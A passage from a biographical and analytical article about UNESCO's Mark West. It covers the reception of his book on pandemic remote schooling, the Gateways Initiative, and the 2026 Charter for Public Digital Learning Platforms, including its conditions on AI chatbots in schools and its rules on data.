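According to Future Campus, West proposes three alternatives. Governments could have kept schools open or closed them for less time. They could have paused formal education while schools were shut. Or they could have supported parents and other caregivers and prioritized materials that need no technology. His examples, mentioned in After Babel, include art kits, building blocks and picture books, which cost far less than a $1,000 laptop. Singer adds printed packets of schoolwork and lessons by radio or television.

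Factor called the idea that packets or broadcasts would have been fairer or more engaging "risible". She may be right about engagement in an American suburb, but she seems to be thinking of children who could get either those or online lessons. Hundreds of millions of children had no internet, and for them a radio lesson was better than a video call they couldn't join.

Viner said that keeping schools open or pausing education was impractical and "incredibly expensive", and that governments had neither the time nor the appetite for careful planning. Lack of time is a strong argument for March 2020 but a much weaker one for 2021, when many schools were still closed. It's also hard to see why a pause would cost more than equipping whole countries with devices, unless he is counting the cost of lost learning. If he is, West would need to show that pupils learned little more from online lessons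 than they would have during a pause.

West's alternatives have problems too. A pause would have taken lessons away from connected pupils without giving any to the rest, and richer families would presumably have hired tutors. A child's enjoyment of an art kit doesn't show that it would have taught as much reading as an online class. West also counts television and radio as ed-tech when describing what pupils depended on, but includes television and radio lessons among the alternatives. His criticism is aimed more narrowly than his definition suggests, at internet-connected devices and platforms, especially when governments relied on nothing else.

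The book makes a very strong case that technology cannot replace schools, and a fairly strong one that internet-only programmes were unfair. It offers much weaker evidence that pupils would have been better off without ed-tech once their schools had closed. Reopening sooner is probably West's best alternative, but whether that was safe is a question about public health as much as education.

### How people received it

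The reaction on publication was friendlier than one might expect, even from the industry. Singer quoted Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, calling the conclusion that societies must watch how digital tools reshape education "incredibly important". Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a non-profit that has received funding from Google, HP and Verizon, agreed that technology is "not a cure-all" but said that online tools had made learning more individual. Education International, which represents teachers' unions and so also has an interest in the question, said that the book confirmed what its members already knew.

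The publisher's page for West's 2025 edition carries praise from several academics. Evgeny Morozov, a well-known critic of solutionism, called the book the most detailed analysis to date of how solutionist rhetoric shapes policy and action. The Financial Times praised its scope, calling it the most extensive examination of the lockdown experience in education. The New York Times quotation, that the book "challenges views that digital technologies are synonymous with educational equality and progress", is nearly the same as a sentence in Singer's news story that describes the findings without endorsing them.

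Some admirers have taken the argument further than the evidence goes. After Babel says that one of West's lessons is to move formal learning away from personal screens, which it explains as phone-free schools with no laptops or tablets on desks. Ravitch, an education activist who founded the Network for Public Education, recommended the book again in May 2026 as a warning about the ed-tech industry in general. There may be good reasons to take laptops out of classrooms, but remote schooling is weak evidence about their effects there. Pupils in the pandemic lost their teachers' presence, their classmates and their school buildings all at once, while a pupil with a laptop in an ordinary lesson still has all three.

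### Recommendations and interviews

In Act 3, West recommends that governments do four things: put the best interests of students and teachers first; reaffirm the primacy of in-person learning; strengthen digital connectivity, skills and content; and protect the right to education from "shrinking ground". He specifically wants the law to guarantee in-person schooling, especially for young children. Singer reported that the book also calls for tighter regulation of online learning tools and more say for teachers in choosing them, and that schools should make sure AI chatbots bring concrete benefits to students before introducing them.

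The recommendation to guarantee in-person schooling depends only on the comparison between remote and ordinary schooling, for which West has good evidence. The recommendation on connectivity may surprise readers who know only the book's title. West told ELA Newsportal that UNESCO is in no way "anti tech", and that public education, which is compulsory and supposed to be free, ought to have public spaces online. He has since pursued that idea through the Gateways Initiative, UNESCO and UNICEF's programme on public digital learning platforms.

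West was still making the same case several years later. In RNZ's *Feature interview*, broadcast in New Zealand on 6 May 2025, he said that technology alone is no substitute for thoughtful policy, trained teachers and human connection, in a pandemic or at any other time. The education researcher Neil Selwyn also interviewed him for a podcast episode, dated 26 February 2026 on Castfox's *Education Technology Society* page. According to Selwyn, in *An ed-tech tragedy … looking back on the COVID-19 pandemic*, West argued that people should use the experience to develop "radically different visions of digital education". The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's interests online, released an undated episode, *Why are the world’s most elite schools turning away from screens*, in which West and one of its youth ambassadors discussed whether ed-tech was living up to its promises.

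### West on his own earlier work

West had once promoted technology for schools. One benefit of phones listed in the 2013 mobile learning guidelines was that they could keep education going when war or disaster closed schools. Ten years later, in a passage that Ravitch reprinted, he wrote that technology had proved "an alarmingly brittle solution" to widespread and extended closures. He now thought that resilience depended mainly on people, and that governments should look to teacher training, smaller classes and better buildings as well as technology.

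This is a real change of emphasis, though not quite a reversal. The guidelines had never presented phones as a panacea, and they dealt mostly with phones that families already owned. Many pandemic programmes needed a good connection and a device suitable for hours of lessons. But the pandemic was the kind of emergency the guidelines were meant for, and families' phones did not keep most of the excluded pupils in school.

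In the ELA Newsportal interview, West comes closest to discussing this when he says that technology "didn't facilitate the outcomes people wanted, us included". "Us" seems to mean UNESCO, and he doesn't mention the guidelines or his own part in them. He hasn't disowned the earlier work either. His biography for the 2025 edition still says that *Reading in the Mobile Era* drew international attention to what inexpensive phones can do for literacy.

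## Current role: public digital learning platforms and AI in schools

While writing the pandemic book, West also worked on an alternative to the commercial platforms that schools had come to rely on. He now leads UNESCO's work on the Gateways Initiative, through which UN agencies help governments run their own online services for teaching and learning.

### His post

West's title varies by source. RNZ called him a "senior policy analyst" in May 2025. The page for his December 2025 session at the education conference OEB, *Ensuring Public Education Extends into Digital Realms*, lists him as Lead for the Gateways Initiative and Lead for the Futures of Education. An undated OEB biography calls him an "Education Specialist" and places him in UNESCO's Future of Learning and Innovation Division. An undated MWC Barcelona page has "Senior Education Specialist" in its heading and "Education Specialist"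 in its text. The most recent source, eLearning Africa's programme for June 2026, describes him as the UNESCO lead for Gateways. These titles probably describe the same job. "Education specialist" appears to be his staff post, and the "lead" titles appear to refer to the projects he runs.

"Futures of Education" is UNESCO's work on where schooling should go in the long term. According to CARNET, West worked closely with the commission behind its report *Reimagining our Futures Together*, which the President of Ethiopia led. (The same biography adds that his Fulbright fellowship was in Azerbaijan.)

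West also manages a team that studies what digital technologies, including AI, mean for education. According to OEB, he considers their effects on health, the environment and budgets as well as on learning. UN News' *‘We need to dismantle the myths’ surrounding AI in education* (2026) names Shafika Isaacs as chief of UNESCO's Section for Technology and AI in Education, so a UNESCO statement about AI in schools is not necessarily West's.

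### What makes a platform public

The *Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms*, published in 2026 by UNESCO, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies), gives the fullest definition of a public digital learning platform. Such a platform is an online space that brings together content, technology, people and learning activities, and that public authorities control or closely oversee. Many platforms start as simple libraries of electronic textbooks.

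Such a platform differs from a commercial product in who governs it. A company may write the software, as long as the government treats the result as public infrastructure. The agencies object that companies designed many popular products for office work, general communication or keeping users engaged. Such products can treat pupils as consumers and leave a school system dependent on one supplier, though the agencies accept that teachers and learners often value them. The boundary is somewhat unclear, because "closely overseen" could cover a company's own product under a strict contract, and the agencies don't say how close the oversight must be.

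A public platform also differs from an online-only school because it supports teachers and pupils who meet in person. The agencies allow one exception, for learners who temporarily can't get to school because of war, disease or disaster and may have no other option. This is a much more modest version of what the 2013 guidelines promised for phones.

### The Rewired Declaration

UNESCO's *Rewired Global Declaration on Connectivity for Education* already included the idea of public platforms. West's biography dates the Declaration to 2022, but ACCESSWIRE (2021) reported that UNESCO and the charity Dubai Cares had launched it in Dubai on 14 December 2021. An earlier OEB biography says that West was leading the project to develop it. RewirEd Summit's *Initiatives & Declarations* also mentions a 22-person advisory group and a consultation that included governments, teachers, young people and companies.

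The Declaration has three principles and eleven commitments. The first principle is to start with the learners who have least. At the time, about two in three children and young people had no internet at home, and in low-income countries often fewer than 10% were connected. West told ELA Newsportal that many ed-tech projects instead target people who already have devices and good connections. The second principle is to invest in free, high-quality digital content, and the third is to develop new ways of teaching online. West cited the rush to copy the classroom into Zoom and Microsoft Teams as an example of what to avoid.

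One of the eleven commitments is to pay for "robust public options for public education on the internet". UNESCO had in mind a free service that follows the national curriculum, works well on a phone and puts the state's material in one place. West made the same point to ELA Newsportal, saying that people's choices "should not be limited to Google Classroom".

Another commitment is that technology should not replace in-person schooling. UNESCO held that digital-only teaching doesn't meet a state's obligations, and suggested there might be a need for "a right to unconnected education". But it discouraged blanket bans on devices, as West and Vosloo had in 2013, and proposed gradually loosening restrictions on connected technology, including in exams. The exam proposal made more sense in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, than it does now that connected pupils can have a chatbot write their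 answers. In the 2026 Charter, which is more cautious about devices, UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU warn that prolonged screen time can harm children's education and development, and add that a good platform may sometimes steer learners away from the screen.

### The Gateways Initiative

In September 2022 the UN held its Transforming Education Summit. The summit's call to action on digital learning, the UN's *Assuring and improving quality public digital learning for all*, cites the Declaration as one of its foundations. UNESCO and UNICEF launched Gateways at the same summit. The founding paper, the UN's *Gateways to Public Digital Learning* (2022), lists four tasks for it: to map existing public platforms, to help countries build and strengthen their own, to share what works, and to set international norms and standards.

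The first phase was due to end in 2025, according to SDG4 Knowledge Hub's *Gateways to Public Digital Learning*, but the initiative has kept growing. In 2026, ITU announced in *Public Digital Learning* that it had joined as a core partner and that more than 35 countries were taking part. UNICEF's *Gateways to Public Digital Learning* lists 33 members as of 2026, including Brazil, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Finland contribute money or help in kind, and host study visits.

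A government that joins agrees only to share information about its main platforms, attend a monthly webinar and take part in UNESCO's annual Digital Learning Week. A long list of members is therefore good evidence of interest, but it does little to show that the members have platforms people use.

### The Charter

The Charter is Gateways' attempt at the fourth task. The draft first opened for public comment at an OEB session on 4 December 2025, where West and Carolina Anselmino of ITU were the listed speakers.

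Sources differ on the launch date. ITU gives 19 March 2026, in Helsinki, while UNICEF (2026) dated its announcement 13 March and wrote that the launch was "today". The 19th is almost certainly right, because both agencies tie the launch to the International Day for Digital Learning, which ITU places on the 19th, and Asia Education Review's *UNESCO, UNICEF, ITU Launch Charter for Public Digital Learning* (2026) followed on the 20th. UNICEF may have prepared its page early. The public therefore had at most fifteen weeks to comment before the final version came out.

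eLearning Africa's biography says that West led the development of the Charter. The text itself is institutional. UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU wrote it with input from fourteen outside experts, then refined it with representatives of Gateways countries and adjusted it after the public comments, though they don't say what they changed. The experts came from organisations that included the World Bank, the UN refugee agency, Creative Commons, EdTech Hub and Education International. None of the organisations that the agencies name is a technology company, although the list is partial.

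The seven principles are that a platform should be:

- public, with a public authority in charge, public money covering most or all of the cost, and trained civil servants to run it
- inclusive, so that it works on cheap phones and poor connections, in the languages learners speak, and for people with disabilities
- pedagogical, which means that teachers lead and that pupils learn together as well as alone
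- complementary to schools, and tied into the national curriculum, budget cycle and other public digital services
- open, with material that anyone may reuse, parts that a government can replace one at a time, and no login needed to read the content
- focused on one or two realistic goals at first, and on needs rather than new technology
- trustworthy, with accurate content, reliable service, designs that suit a child's age and careful handling of data.

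Most of this is sensible and hard to object to, partly because the principles are voluntary "signposts" that each government interprets for itself. But a ministry will have difficulty following all seven at once. A platform that doesn't require a login can't easily distinguish a 7-year-old from a 17-year-old, yet the agencies want different designs for each. They also want data on how specific groups of users behave and whether their learning improves, which is harder to collect without logins. The agencies acknowledge that openness has to be balanced against safety, but they leave governments to decide how.

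### What the Charter requires of AI

UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU welcome automated translation on public platforms because it makes it much cheaper to offer lessons in several languages, and they accept that AI software that adjusts to a pupil's level can improve learning. Their conditions for using AI are mostly about chatbots. They want governments to test these continuously for accuracy, safety and suitability for the child's age and culture. They say a chatbot should stick to education and help pupils without doing all their thinking for them, and that teachers should be able to review and override what it produces.

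They also want AI tools to come across as machines and don't want chatbots to offer children companionship because, they argue, children are more likely than adults to see a machine as human and as an authority. West's 2019 report had similarly asked companies to make voice assistants announce that they weren't human.

Continuous testing is hard for a ministry, particularly if a company supplies the chatbot and can change its underlying model. The agencies suggest working with technology auditing authorities, but many countries without a decent platform presumably don't have such authorities either.

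The agencies are also sceptical about what chatbots add, and ask why a pupil should discuss a book with one rather than with a teacher and classmates. This is convincing where there is a good teacher. But UNESCO itself estimates, according to UN News, that the world will need another 44 million teachers by 2030, and for a pupil without a teacher, the choice may be between a chatbot and no discussion. The Charter's best answer is to build platforms for teachers first, which can help where most pupils have no devices.

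### Who controls the data

The agencies say platforms should collect only data that serves a clear educational purpose, anonymise it by default and never use it commercially. As a rule, no one should use it to punish a pupil. The agencies also write that user data should "never be accessible to third parties", but elsewhere they call for policies on third-party access and for sharing information with researchers. They may mean that outsiders should see only anonymised data.

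The Charter differs more from the Declaration on personal data. In 2021 UNESCO wanted individuals to own and control their data, and learners to be able to opt out of data collection where possible. In the Charter, UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU put data under "national jurisdiction and public control". They also want to end long terms and conditions, rightly arguing that a pupil in compulsory education has no real choice about accepting them. But keeping data from companies doesn't protect a family from its own government, and a pupil whose state tends to watch its citizens might well prefer the right to opt out. Being able to read without logging in helps, as long as governments allow it.

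### Can governments keep platforms running?

National digital learning platforms have a mixed record so far. For a 2022 report, UNICEF and EdTech Hub examined 471 of them across 184 countries. According to UNICEF's summary, a third of those developed during the pandemic were no longer fully functional only about two years after schools first closed, because governments had shut them down or let them go out of date. Some were emergency services that were no longer needed, so not every closure was a failure. But even a fully functional platform may have few users, or its users may learn little.

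The Charter's advice on funding and staff addresses this problem. UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU want funding that outlasts a single budget or government, and they warn against renaming a platform whenever the politics change. Where the money would come from is less clear. UNICEF said at the launch that education funding was set to fall by $3.2 billion.

Some governments are still at an early stage of this work. The Philippines joined Gateways in 2026, according to GMA News' *Philippines joins UNESCO initiative on public digital learning*. Shirley Agrupis, who chairs its Commission on Higher Education, said that Filipinos were already very active online and that the more important question was how well this supported learning. The commission is extending fibre and satellite internet to remote campuses in a country of more than 7,600 islands. It is also training lecturers to use AI and offering free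 digital libraries.

Agrupis hoped to learn from other members how to choose and govern good content and keep it aligned with the curriculum. The commission also wanted to know how they judge whether spending on digital education improves learning. These are basic questions, and the Philippines doesn't yet have a record within Gateways from which to answer them. The Philippine announcement also came from the body responsible for universities, although the Charter is mainly about primary and secondary schools. Overall, there is good evidence that governments can launch platforms quickly, but much less that they can keep them useful for years.

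### West's own statements about AI

West has said much less in public about AI in classrooms than about remote schooling. His clearest public position comes from the closing debate at eLearning Africa in Dakar in May 2023, on the motion that AI would do African education more harm than good. ELA Newsportal announced beforehand that West would support the motion alongside Francisca Oladipo, a computer scientist and university vice-chancellor. Michael Onyango, a member of a Kenyan government taskforce on AI, and Donald Clark, an ed-tech entrepreneur, were to oppose it. ITEdgeNews (2023) confirmed afterwards that West took part, but did not report his arguments or the result.

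The debate is limited evidence of West's own views, because organisers need speakers on both sides and people often argue a position more strongly than they hold it. The motion does fit his account of the pandemic, in which technology helped connected pupils most. It fits less well with a Charter he led, which allows AI under conditions, though he could think both that AI will probably do harm and that governments can reduce it.

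His more recent appearances don't make his views any clearer. In June 2026, eLearning Africa listed him as chair of a session on AI as a practical support tool for teachers, but chairing it doesn't mean he agrees with that description. It also listed him at a session that launched the book *The algorithm in the room*.

UNESCO's wider work on AI doesn't show what West himself thinks either. In September 2026, UNESCO opened a consultation on education in the age of AI, with background papers on subjects including learner safety, procurement and the full cost of owning AI systems. Downes (2026), in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*, credits the papers to UNESCO and doesn't mention West. West appears to have made no public statement about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risks from AI.
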